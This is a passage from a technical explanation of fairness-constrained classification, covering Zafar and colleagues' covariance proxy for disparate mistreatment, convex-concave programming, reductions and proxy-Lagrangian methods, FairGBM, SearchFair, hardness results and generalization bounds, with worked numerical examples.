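
The error rates also change only when somebody crosses the boundary. Moving the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 changes neither rate, so an algorithm that improves the weights by following a slope has none to follow. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), a journal article that extends the 2017 method, gives both difficulties as reasons for using a substitute.

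Working with the exact rates is possible but takes a lot of computation. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, do this for disparate impact, using binary variables to record which side of a threshold each person is on. They point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

### The earlier constraint on selection rates

The substitute in the 2017 method comes from a companion paper on disparate impact, *Fairness Constraints*. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted a classifier to give positive decisions to equal shares of both groups. Those shares also jump whenever somebody crosses the decision boundary, so they replaced the shares with the covariance between the protected attribute and $d_\theta(x)$, the signed distance from a person to the boundary, which is positive on the side where the classifier predicts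 "yes".

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. With $\bar z$ for the share of people who have $z=1$ and $\bar d$ for the average distance, it is

$$E[(z-\bar z)(d-\bar d)] = E[(z-\bar z)\,d] \approx \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i).$$

The term with $\bar d$ drops out because $z-\bar z$ averages zero. If the groups have $N_0$ and $N_1$ members, with average distances $\bar d_0$ and $\bar d_1$, the sum simplifies to

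$$\frac{N_0N_1}{N^2}\,(\bar d_1-\bar d_0).$$

The constraint keeps the groups' average distances close together, in the hope that their selection rates will also be close. For a linear classifier, $d_\theta(x)=\theta^T x$, so the covariance is linear in the weights and the constraint is convex. A standard solver can then find the best weights that satisfy it.

However, this constraint does not depend on the intercept, the constant that a linear model adds to everyone's score. Adding 5 to every score may move many people across the decision boundary, but it leaves the difference between the groups' average scores unchanged. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows two parallel boundaries with the same covariance but different gaps in selection rates.

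### Counting only the mistakes

For disparate mistreatment, the covariance should depend on wrong decisions only. Zafar and colleagues therefore replace $d$ with

$$g_\theta(y,x)=\min\big(0,\;y\,d_\theta(x)\big).$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so $y\,d$ is positive when the person is on the correct side of the boundary and negative otherwise. This makes $g$ zero for every correct decision, and minus the distance to the boundary for every mistake. Two variants pick out one type of mistake:

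$$g^{FP}=\min\Big(0,\tfrac{1-y}{2}\,y\,d_\theta(x)\Big),\qquad g^{FN}=\min\Big(0,\tfrac{1+y}{2}\,y\,d_\theta(x)\Big).$$

The factor $(1-y)/2$ is 1 for true negatives and 0 for true positives, and $(1+y)/2$ is the reverse. For people at a distance of 2 from the boundary, the three functions give these values:

| True label | Signed distance | Decision | $g$ | $g^{FP}$ | $g^{FN}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
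| Positive | 2 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | −2 | false negative | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Negative | 2 | false positive | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Negative | −2 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The covariance proxy is the covariance between $z$ and the chosen version of $g$. Training minimizes the loss while keeping the proxy between $-c$ and $c$, where $c$ is a threshold that replaces the slack. Equalizing both false positive and false negative rates requires a separate constraint for each.

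*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes both proxies as replacements for a yes-or-no step function. The earlier proxy uses the score itself, and the mistreatment proxy uses the smaller of the score and zero. Because that second function bends at zero, the mistreatment proxy does respond to changes in the intercept, but the constraint is no longer convex.

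### Convex-concave programming

Zafar and colleagues next split the sum by group. Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the training records of the two groups. Since $\bar z=N_1/N$, each member of group 0 has the coefficient $-N_1/N$ and each member of group 1 has $N_0/N$. Leaving out the constant $1/N$, as they do, gives

$$-c\;\le\;-\frac{N_1}{N}\sum_{D_0} g_\theta(y,x)+\frac{N_0}{N}\sum_{D_1} g_\theta(y,x)\;\le\; c.$$

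They say that $g$ is convex in $\theta$, and repeat this in the journal version. For a linear boundary, $g$ is concave, because it is the minimum of two linear functions of the weights, 0 and $y\,\theta^T x$. For example, $\min(0,t)$ is $-2$ at $t=-2$ and 0 at $t=2$. At the midpoint, $t=0$, it is 0, but a convex function could be no higher there than the average of the two values, $-1$.

The slip is harmless because the two groups' coefficients have opposite signs. A convex $g$ would make group 1's sum convex and group 0's concave, and a concave $g$ does the reverse. Either way, the constraint is one convex function minus another.

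This is easier to see with $h=-g=\max(0,-y\,\theta^T x)$, which is convex and measures how far a person is on the wrong side of the boundary. The two halves of the constraint become

$$\frac{N_1}{N}\sum_{D_0}h-\frac{N_0}{N}\sum_{D_1}h\le c,\qquad \frac{N_0}{N}\sum_{D_1}h-\frac{N_1}{N}\sum_{D_0}h\le c.$$

The convex-concave procedure handles constraints of this form by repeatedly solving easier problems:

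1. Start from some weights, such as those of the unconstrained classifier.
2. In each constraint, replace the sum that has the minus sign with its tangent at the current weights, which is linear.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem to get new weights.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the solution stops changing.

The tangent is the sum of $-y\,\theta^T x$ over the people in that group whom the current weights misclassify, and this list stays fixed as $\theta$ changes. If new weights move one of them 2 units onto the correct side, that person contributes $-2$ to the tangent but 0 to $h$. If the new weights misclassify somebody who was not on the list, the sum omits that person.

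A tangent never lies above a convex function, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function makes the constraint stricter, and any weights that satisfy it also satisfy the original constraint. Once a round's weights satisfy the original constraint, they are still allowed in the next round, so the loss cannot rise from then on.

The unconstrained classifier usually violates the constraint, though, and there may be no way to satisfy the stricter version when training starts from it. *Variations and Extensions of the Convex-Concave Procedure* (Lipp and Boyd, 2016) extends the procedure to such starting points by letting early rounds violate the constraints, with a penalty that increases each round.

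This extension is essential when $c=0$. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the two weighted sums of $h$, and let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be their tangents. The stricter constraints require $H_0\le T_1$ and $H_1\le T_0$. Since $T_1\le H_1$ and $T_0\le H_0$, all four must be equal. That happens only if nobody whose errors the constraint counts crosses the boundary in that round. So when $c=0$, the procedure can change those people's decisions only while it still violates the constraint.

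Zafar and colleagues use *DCCP*, a software package described in *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016). The package converts the problem to a standard form and solves it. It accepts constraints built from convex or concave functions and uses a set of rules to determine whether each function is convex or concave. It therefore handles $\min(0,y\,\theta^Tx)$ correctly even if a researcher's paper mislabels it.

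For logistic regression, the complete problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^N \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^Tx_i}\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \Big|-\frac{N_1}{N}\sum_{D_0}\min(0,\,y\,\theta^Tx)+\frac{N_0}{N}\sum_{D_1}\min(0,\,y\,\theta^Tx)\Big|\le c.$$

The logarithm is the logistic loss $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$ written out. The same constraint works with other classifiers that learn a boundary by minimizing a convex loss, such as support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin around it.

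The constraint and the logistic loss treat serious mistakes similarly. For somebody 3 units on the wrong side of the decision boundary, $h$ is 3 and the logistic loss is 3.05, and the two get closer as the distance grows. So the constraint compares roughly how much loss each group's serious mistakes cause, rather than how many mistakes there are.

### One distant mistake can balance two near ones

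Suppose each group has ten true negatives and the groups are equal in size.

| | False positives | Distance from boundary | False positive rate | Sum of $g^{FP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 1 and 1 | 20% | −2 |
| Group B | 1 | 2 | 10% | −2 |

The covariance is zero, so the classifier satisfies even the strictest constraint, although group A's false positive rate is twice group B's.

The error rates can also be equal when the covariance is not zero. Zafar and colleagues write that the covariance will be close to zero if the error rates are equal, and in the journal version they add, about the disparate-impact proxy, that the converse does not hold. Neither direction holds in general. Suppose each group has one false positive among its ten actual negatives, at distance 1 from the boundary in group A and distance 2 in group B. Both false positive rates are 10 percent, but the covariance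 is not zero. More data would not bring the covariance to zero if mistakes in one group really do tend to lie further from the boundary.

The proxy can even be larger when the groups' error rates are equal than when they differ. In the earlier example with one feature, the distance from the boundary is the feature value minus the threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, each group has one false positive, 1.5 units from the boundary in group A and 0.5 in group B. The error rates are equal, but the absolute covariance among the four people is 0.125, its highest value at any threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, the absolute covariance is only 0.0625, although the error rates differ by 50 percentage points. A limit of 0.1 would therefore allow the threshold of 1.5 but not 2.5.

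Zafar's doctoral thesis, *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), describes a similar failure of the disparate-impact proxy. In its example, five women score −1 and one scores 5, so the women's average is zero. The men's average is also zero, but half of the men are above the boundary, compared with one woman in six. Zafar blames the outlier, notes that outliers can harm any learning task, and suggests removing them before training. Removing outliers would not fix the example with two false positives against one, because it has none.

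Lohaus and colleagues compared each proxy with the true gap in selection rates for many linear boundaries with different slopes and intercepts. The version with $\min(0,\cdot)$ was closer than the plain covariance but still far from the true gap, especially for classifiers that do not give everyone the same prediction. The mathematics for false negative rates is the same, except that it covers only people whose true label is positive.

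They also found that a flexible model can satisfy the plain covariance constraint without becoming fairer. They trained classifiers with curved boundaries on 1,000 records from the Adult census dataset. With little penalty on complexity, tightening the fairness constraint had no effect on the selection gap. Their explanation is that a flexible model can change a few people's scores by a lot, which shifts the covariance but changes hardly any decisions. The mistreatment proxy has a similar weakness, since moving one misclassified person further from the boundary changes $g$ but not the error rate. The loss discourages this, though, because it rises as a mistake gets more extreme.

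### Base rates and the 2019 correction

The 2017 proxy for false positives has another problem, unrelated to distance. It averages over everyone in a group, while the false positive rate counts only people whose actual label is negative. Two groups with equal false positive rates but different base rates can therefore have different proxy averages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
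| True negatives | 80 | 40 |
| False positives, all at distance 1 | 8 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average $g^{FP}$, whole group | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Average $g^{FP}$, true negatives only | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The covariance over the whole dataset is 0.01 rather than zero. If all false positives stayed at distance 1, a covariance of zero would require the same number in each group. With six in each, the false positive rates would be 7.5 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B, so the constraint would have created disparate mistreatment where there was none.

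The journal version and Zafar's thesis both correct this. They compute the false positive covariance only over true negatives. If $N_0^-$ and $N_1^-$ are the numbers of true negatives in the two groups and $N^-$ is their total, the constraint becomes

$$\Big|-\frac{N_1^-}{N^-}\sum_{D_0^-}g_\theta+\frac{N_0^-}{N^-}\sum_{D_1^-}g_\theta\Big|\le c.$$

In the example, the left side is $\frac{40}{120}\cdot 8-\frac{80}{120}\cdot 4=0$, as it should be. The false negative constraint likewise uses only actual positives. The constraint on overall misclassification needs no correction, because that rate is a share of the whole group. In the journal version, Zafar and colleagues say that the 2017 form "would not fully remove disparate mistreatment" when base rates differ. This understates the problem if the 2017 form can also create a gap.

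The 2017 error may have affected the published COMPAS results. In that version of the data, 48 percent of black defendants and 61 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. If all false positives were equally far from the boundary, a covariance of zero would leave the false positive rate 28 percent higher for black defendants (for example, 27 percent versus 21 percent). By the same reasoning, the false negative rate would be about a third higher for white defendants (for example, 40 percent versus 30 percent). In the 2017 experiment, the false positive rate remained 6 percentage points higher for black defendants, and the false negative rate remained 10 points higher for white defendants.

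The match is not conclusive, because any incomplete correction would leave gaps in the same directions, and Zafar and colleagues suggested that the small dataset was probably the cause. But *Fair classification demo*, the guide to the corrected code, reports false positive rates of 24 percent for black defendants and 25 percent for white defendants after training with the constraint. One would expect this result if base rates caused much of the gap, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

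The correction keeps the same $g$ in both 2019 texts, so two mistakes near the decision boundary in one group can still balance one distant mistake in the other.

### Choosing the threshold and running the code

The slack $\epsilon$ is in percentage points, but $c$ is in units of distance, and no general formula converts one to the other. Zafar writes in the thesis that, for the disparate-impact proxy, the relationship depends on the classifier and the dataset, and only experiments can determine it. Someone who wants the false positive rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points has to try several values of $c$ and measure the error rates each time.

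In the 2017 experiments, Zafar and colleagues first trained an unconstrained classifier and computed its covariance, $c^*$. They then set $c=m\,c^*$ for values of $m$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $m$ should give more equal error rates.

Values of $m$ between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret, because $\theta^Tx$ is a distance only up to a scale factor, the length of $\theta$. Halving the weights halves every $g$, and so halves the covariance, but leaves every decision the same. A classifier could satisfy the constraint for $m=0.5$ this way without changing any error rate. The loss discourages this, since shrinking the weights makes the predicted probabilities worse, but part of any fall in covariance may still come from less confident scores. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, except that setting all the weights to zero always satisfies the constraint.

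Zafar and colleagues released their code as a Python repository, *fair classification*. The main demonstrations in its guide set the covariance threshold to zero. The later package fairensics copies the repository's training functions. For each group, its source code adds up $\min(0,\cdot)$ over the relevant mistakes and multiplies the sum by the group's coefficient. It divides by the number of true negatives for a false positive constraint, or true positives for a false negative one. It requires the two groups' totals to differ by no more than the threshold, which is zero by default.

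The fairensics code starts from the unconstrained solution and runs the convex-concave procedure for at most 50 rounds, multiplying the penalty on constraint violations by 1.2 each round. The initial penalty is 0.005 in fairensics but 5 in the guide's demonstration, so the two might reach different classifiers from the same data. If the final weights still break the constraint, fairensics issues a warning that suggests checking whether the result meets the constraint in practice or considering a higher initial penalty. The code checks only the covariance, so even without a warning the user still has to compute the error rates.

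The fairensics code handles only two groups and stops with an error if the attribute has more. In the journal version, Zafar and colleagues suggest turning an attribute with $k$ values into $k$ yes-or-no attributes, with a constraint for each. They also suggest adding constraints for combinations such as black women, because a classifier could have equal error rates for men and women, and for black and white people, but still make more mistakes about black women.

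### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The convex-concave procedure does not guarantee the best solution. Lipp and Boyd call it a local heuristic and note that it covers very hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. A different starting point may lead to a more accurate classifier with the same covariance. By contrast, the earlier disparate-impact constraint is convex, so no other weights can lower the loss without worsening the covariance.

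The earlier method, for disparate impact, can also minimize the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of its lowest value, which suits an employer who can accept only a limited drop in accuracy. Zafar and colleagues say that standard solvers do not support the same approach for disparate mistreatment, because the quantity to minimize would be neither convex nor concave. A common reformulation seems to avoid this problem by adding a variable $t$, requiring the covariance to lie between $-t$ and $t$, and minimizing $t$. This puts the covariance back into a constraint, which the solver can handle, though still without a guarantee of the best solution.

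Small datasets cause trouble because training estimates the population covariance from the sample. The COMPAS experiment had 2,639 training records, and only the misclassified people among them contribute to the proxy. A small group can be a problem even in a large dataset. When Zafar tested the disparate-impact constraint on several racial groups in the Adult data, selection rates became nearly equal for all groups except "Other", which made up 0.8 percent of the records. Setting thresholds after training is less affected because it uses one score per person rather than all the features.

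The method still cannot equalize false discovery or false omission rates. In the journal version, Zafar and colleagues say that a covariance for these rates is easy to define, but the resulting constraint does not convert easily into the convex-concave form.

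## Later training methods and what they can guarantee

A classifier can satisfy the covariance constraint and still have very unequal error rates, so researchers later developed training methods to constrain the error rates themselves. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues do this without changing the learning algorithm. They train an ordinary classifier many times on reweighted data, adjusting the weights after each round according to how much its error rates differ between groups.

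### The reductions approach

The method looks for a randomized classifier $Q$, which is a list of ordinary classifiers with a probability for each. For every new person, $Q$ draws one classifier from the list and uses its decision. Averaging two acceptable weight vectors may give an unacceptable one. Randomizing avoids this problem because a fair coin toss between two classifiers has error rates exactly halfway between theirs. More generally, the gap between groups is a linear function of the probabilities.

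The problem is then

$$\min_Q\ \text{err}(Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_k(Q)\le\epsilon\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K,$$

where $\text{err}(Q)$ is the share of wrong decisions. For equalized odds, each $g_k$ takes the people with one true label and compares how often one group gets a positive decision with how often everybody does. Two groups, two labels and two directions of difference make eight inequalities. The comparison is with everybody, so a limit of 5 points on each $g_k$ allows the two groups to differ by up to 10.

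The same form covers many other conditions, but not equal false discovery rates. It requires each rate's denominator to be independent of the classifier, and the denominator of the false discovery rate depends on it. Zafar and colleagues faced the same obstacle.

Agarwal and colleagues turn the constraints into penalties with the Lagrangian

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(g_k(Q)-\epsilon\big),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0.$$

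They treat $L$ as the score in a two-player game. A learner chooses $Q$ to make $L$ small, and an opponent chooses the penalties $\lambda_k$, which may add up to at most $B$, to make $L$ large. If $Q$ violates a constraint, the opponent can assign all of $B$ to that constraint's penalty, so when $B$ is large, the learner does best by satisfying the constraints at least approximately. The solution is the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

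The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Set each penalty to $\lambda_k = B e^{\theta_k}/(1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j})$, where $\theta_k$ is a running total that starts at zero.
2. Train the classifier $h$ that minimizes $L$ for these penalties.
3. Measure the error rates of $h$ on the training data and add $\eta\,(g_k(h)-\epsilon)$ to each $\theta_k$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Penalties grow on the constraints that $h$ breaks.
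4. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ against the other's average play. The result is a random draw from all the classifiers trained so far, with equal probabilities.

Step 2 is an ordinary training problem with unequal costs. Once the penalties are fixed, $L$ is a sum over people, so each person has a cost for a positive decision and a cost for a negative one. For equalized odds, a negative decision costs 1 if the true label is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive decision for somebody in group $a$ with true label $y$ costs

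$$\mathbf 1\{y \text{ is negative}\}+\frac{\lambda_{(a,y)}}{p_{(a,y)}}-\sum_{a'}\frac{\lambda_{(a',y)}}{p_{(\star,y)}}.$$

Here $p_{(a,y)}$ is the share of the data that is in group $a$ and has label $y$, $p_{(\star,y)}$ is the share that has label $y$ in any group, and $\lambda_{(a,y)}$ is the penalty in one direction minus the penalty in the other. Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can use these costs. Each person's training label is the decision with the lower cost, and their weight is the difference between the two costs.

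### The game played on prior offences

In the earlier invented example, with 1,000 people in each group and prior offences as the only feature, flagging everyone with many priors gave a false positive rate of 46 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Suppose the constraint covers only false positive rates, compares the groups directly and allows a gap of 10 percentage points. Of the 2,000 people, 520 are harmless members of group A, a share of 0.26, and 610 are harmless members of group B, a share of 0.305. With a net penalty $\lambda$ on A's excess, flagging a harmless person counts as $1+\lambda/0.26$ errors in group A and $1-\lambda/0.305$ errors in group B.

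| $\lambda$ | Cost of flagging a harmless member of A | Cost of flagging a harmless member of B | Cost of missing a reoffender | Cheapest group-blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flag people with many priors |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1 | Flag people with many priors |
| 0.4 | 2.54 | −0.31 | 1 | Flag nobody |

At a penalty of 0.4, flagging a harmless member of B lowers the training loss, so the conversion gives these people a positive training label with a weight of 0.31. The learner never receives anyone's group. The penalty affects its rule only because harmless people with many priors are mostly in group A, so flagging people with that record adds more to the loss.

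The rule with the lowest penalized error changes at $\lambda=0.34$. Below that value the gap is 26 points, so the penalty rises, and above it the gap is zero, so the penalty falls. The rounds therefore alternate between the two rules, and their average settles at a gap of 10 points. The final classifier flags people with many priors 38 percent of the time and otherwise flags nobody. It misclassifies 40.1 percent of people, compared with 34.5 percent for the unconstrained rule. Without randomizing, the best rule within the slack is to flag nobody, which misclassifies 43.5 percent.

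Randomizing therefore improves accuracy here, but two people with identical records can get different decisions, which a court or a bank may find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that returns one ordinary classifier. It tries a grid of penalties, trains a classifier for each, and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and equality. Equalized odds needs only a two-dimensional grid for two groups, but it needs six dimensions for four groups, which they consider too much computation.

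### What the guarantee requires

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if step 2 always finds the best classifier of its type, the result is nearly as accurate on new people as any randomized classifier of that type that meets the constraints. With $n$ training records, the difference in error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for most common types of classifier. The result's error-rate gaps can exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, where $n_j$ is the number of records with a particular label in a particular group. The original covariance method has no such guarantee.

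The worst-case bound on running time is very large. Limiting the penalties to a total of $B$ can leave an extra gap of $(1+2\nu)/B$, so keeping this gap to about one percentage point requires $B=100$. For two groups and equalized odds, the bound on the number of rounds is $16B^2\log 9/\nu^2$, or about 3.5 billion when $\nu=0.01$, though real runs use far fewer.

A bigger reservation is that the proof assumes step 2 uses an algorithm that minimizes the weighted number of mistakes, which no fast algorithm can always do, even for linear classifiers. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimize a smooth loss instead. They also gave every method the protected attribute as a feature, to be fair to post-hoc adjustment, so the published results are for group-aware classifiers. The method can also train group-blind classifiers, but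 these experiments do not show how accurate those classifiers would be.

### Smooth proxies for the gradient, true rates for the penalty

Neural networks learn by following a slope, which error rates lack. One could replace the rates with a smooth proxy throughout, but training would then satisfy the constraint on the proxy, not on the rates themselves. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues described training as a game between two players, one adjusting the network's weights and the other adjusting a penalty on the error-rate gap. They noticed that only the first player needs a slope, because the second can set the penalty from the current size of the gap, which can be found by counting errors.

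So the two players get different objectives. With $g_k$ for the true constraint and $\tilde g_k$ for a smooth upper bound on it, the learner adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\lambda_0\,\text{loss}(\theta)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\tilde g_k(\theta),$$

while the opponent adjusts the penalties to increase $\sum_k\lambda_k\,g_k(\theta)$. The penalties and $\lambda_0$ add up to 1. In the earlier example where one distant mistake balanced two near ones, the covariance was zero and its constraint had no further effect. Here the penalty would keep growing as long as the counted rates differed by more than the slack.

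The method guarantees that the final randomized classifier approximately satisfies the true constraints on the training data. However, it only guarantees a loss about as low as that of the best classifier that satisfies the *proxy* constraints, which can be much stricter. The proofs again assume an idealized optimizer for the learner's side, but in practice Cotter and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent.

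After training, a linear program shortens the list of classifiers used in the random draw. It picks the best probabilities for the classifiers from all the rounds, and its solution needs at most one more classifier than there are constraints. Equalized odds for two groups takes four inequalities if the groups are compared directly, so five classifiers are enough. Using only the last classifier avoids randomness but loses the guarantee, and training may never settle because the two players can keep cycling.

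Cotter and colleagues recommend defining a constraint's slack as a fixed number of percentage points rather than as a ratio. If each group's false positive rate may be at most 125 percent of the overall rate, the limit for a group rises from 25 to 50 percent when the overall rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. Training can then loosen the constraint by raising the false positive rate for every group.

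### FairGBM

Banks and insurers often prefer gradient-boosted decision trees to neural networks for data in tables. Boosting builds a model from small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the sum so far. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, apply the idea of a proxy for the learner and true rates for the penalties to this kind of model. For a harmless person with score $s$, where a positive score means a flag, the false positive proxy is $\log(1+e^{s})$. Each round has two steps:

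1. Fit a new tree to the slope of the loss plus the penalized proxies, and add it to the model.
2. Count the actual error rates and raise or lower each penalty in proportion to how far the gap is above or below the slack.

With boosting, the randomized classifier also takes up little storage. The model after round 50 is the first 50 trees, so drawing at random among the rounds' models means using a random number of trees from one model. The reductions approach has to train a separate model in every round, and Cruz and colleagues allowed it ten per run in their comparison. FairGBM also produces scores, not just decisions. A fraud team needs scores if it can investigate only a fixed number of cases, and FairGBM can equalize error rates at the threshold the team will use.

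Cruz and colleagues apply the proxy method's theoretical guarantee to FairGBM, but this seems doubtful because the guarantee requires each proxy constraint to be at least as large as the true one. FairGBM's constraint subtracts one group's proxy from another's, and an upper bound on each rate doesn't give an upper bound on their difference. The method may still work well because the penalties respond to the counted rates, but users should check those rates instead of relying on the theorem. They should also check them when using all the trees, a common practice that has no guarantee even in theory.

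### When relaxed constraints fail

Lohaus and colleagues used six real datasets to test how much relaxing the constraint matters. They left the protected attribute out of the features, set the permitted gap to zero, and repeated each experiment ten times. Their baselines included two linear relaxations, one of which was the covariance constraint on selection rates from the earlier work on disparate impact. They did not test the disparate mistreatment version of that constraint in these experiments, though they criticized it on other grounds.

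On Dutch census data, the linear relaxations did reasonably well with straight decision boundaries but failed with flexible curved ones. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they brought little or no improvement with either kind of boundary. Only the approach of Cotter and colleagues and a new method called SearchFair reliably produced small gaps on the three datasets in the main article.

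Another relaxation, by Wu and colleagues, has a guarantee of little practical value. The method replaces the true gap with a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound and limits each, but there may be no classifier that meets both limits. On a toy dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that the problem had no solution unless the permitted gap in selection rates was above 1.13, which is more than the largest possible gap of 1.

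SearchFair uses a relaxation to steer training but judges the result by the true gap. It minimizes

$$\text{loss}(f)+\lambda R(f)+\beta\,\Omega(f),$$

where $R$ is a convex stand-in for the gap, with its sign, and $\Omega$ discourages complex models. With a small $\lambda$, the classifier favours one group, and with a large $\lambda$ it favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with $\lambda$, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Ten rounds of halving the interval usually come close enough.

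The result is a single classifier with no random draw, and the relaxation can be crude as long as it pushes the gap past zero. But the search adjusts only one number, so it closes only one gap. Lohaus and colleagues apply it to selection rates and to equal opportunity. Equalized odds would require closing two gaps at once. The method also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the Adult census data, every method that equalized selection rates gave almost everyone the same prediction.

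### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the reductions approach more than replaced it. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) adapts the game to predictions with more than two classes. Equalized odds must then hold for every pair of true and predicted classes. With two groups and k classes, this requires 4k² inequalities, or 400 for ten classes.

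*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) starts from the best possible rule and designs training to approach it. It handles several protected attributes and requires fairness for every combination of them, such as black women. The allowed disparity can be a difference or a ratio. The theory covers group-blind classifiers and equal overall error rates, which Yang, Huang and Chang say earlier theories of this kind left out.

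OptFair, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, has perhaps the most complete theory of these methods. It is group-blind, handles any number of classes, and turns training into a series of problems with unequal costs, as the reductions approach does. The main addition is a term that rewards some randomness in the decisions. In the example of prior offences, a tiny change in the penalty around 0.34 switched the rule from flagging everybody with many priors to flagging nobody. OptFair's best rule instead gives class $i$ the probability

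$$\frac{e^{\beta_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where $\beta_i(x)$ is the chance that $i$ is the right class, adjusted by the penalties, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. The probability of a flag then changes gradually with the penalty, which makes the best penalties easier to find. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule goes back to picking the class with the highest $\beta$.

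Zhang and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the amount of data grows, and report better trade-offs than existing methods on several datasets. Yang and colleagues also report that their methods compare favourably with existing ones. Each group evaluated its own methods separately, so these results do not establish which group's methods are better.

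Constraints on error rates are still difficult to handle when training neural networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as non-convex, non-smooth and large in scale.

### Equal error rates can make an easy problem hard

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove every difficulty. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) study the hinge loss, a convex loss equal to $\max(0,1-yf)$ for a prediction $f$ and a label $y=\pm1$. They prove that matching the loss of the best linear classifier that has equal error rates is computationally hard, although finding the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss is easy without that requirement.

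The theorem concerns any algorithm that always finds a predictor whose hinge loss is within $\tfrac18$ of that benchmark and whose true and false positive rates each differ between two groups by less than $\tfrac18$. The predictor may be randomized and need not be linear. In the worst case, such an algorithm takes more than polynomial time, meaning that its running time eventually outgrows every fixed power of the number of features. (The theorem's wording is "exponential time", but the proof supports only this weaker claim.)

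The result depends on an unproved assumption about K-XOR formulas. Each condition in such a formula specifies whether an odd or even number of its $K$ yes-or-no variables must be true. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can recognize that a random set of these conditions is far from satisfiable.

Earlier work had shown that, under this assumption, it is hard to do even slightly better than guessing on some classification problems, although a linear rule with few mistakes exists. Woodworth and colleagues hide such a problem inside a small group:

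1. One group, with 1/16 of the people, has the hard problem's data.
2. The other group, with 15/16 of the people, has only two possible feature patterns. Its labels are arranged so that the obvious rule has exactly the same error rates as the best linear rule for the hard problem.
3. A predictor with low loss must do well on the large group, because it dominates the average.
4. Nearly equal error rates then force the predictor to do well on the small group too, which solves the hard problem.

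Without the fairness condition, a predictor could ignore the small group with little increase in overall error. This is a worst case, and real loan or court data may not resemble it, but it explains why each practical method makes a compromise. Zafar and colleagues constrain a proxy and accept a solution that may be only locally best. The reductions approach leaves the hard part of the problem to a learning algorithm that the proof assumes to be perfect.

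### From the training sample to the population

A classifier that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new people. Even on the training data, the constraint should allow some difference between the groups' error rates, because exact equality can be too restrictive. If one group has two people with a given label and the other has three, the possible rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The two groups' rates can be equal only if the classifier gives everyone with that label the same prediction.

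For a classifier that minimizes mistakes subject to a slack of $\epsilon$ on the sample, Woodworth and colleagues show that with high probability the gap in the population is at most

$$\epsilon + C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n\,p_{\min}}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $p_{\min}$ is the share of people in the smallest cell. A cell is everyone in one group who has the same label. $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. For linear classifiers, it is one more than the number of features.

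A better proof could not remove the dependence on flexibility. Woodworth and colleagues show this with a case where training has to choose from a list of rules. Suppose the list has 1,000 rules and there are 10,000 training records, with 100 in the smallest cell. One rule misclassifies 4 percent of people in every cell, so it is perfectly fair. The other 999 make errors only in the smallest cell, where each misclassifies 4 percent of people.

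Each of these 999 rules has a $0.96^{100}$, or 1.7 percent, chance of making no mistakes on the 100 records, so about 17 of them will make none. Such a rule also has equal error rates on the sample, so training picks one, and the chosen rule has a 4-point gap in the population. With a million rules to choose from, the same calculation allows a gap of about 9 points.

### Constrain, then correct on fresh data

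Woodworth and colleagues therefore propose two steps, each using half of the data. The first step trains the most accurate classifier whose error rates on its half are nearly equal across groups. The second step measures that classifier's error rates on the other half and corrects the remaining gap by changing some decisions at random. This step can hardly overfit because it sets only four numbers, the probabilities of a final "yes" for each combination of group and original decision.

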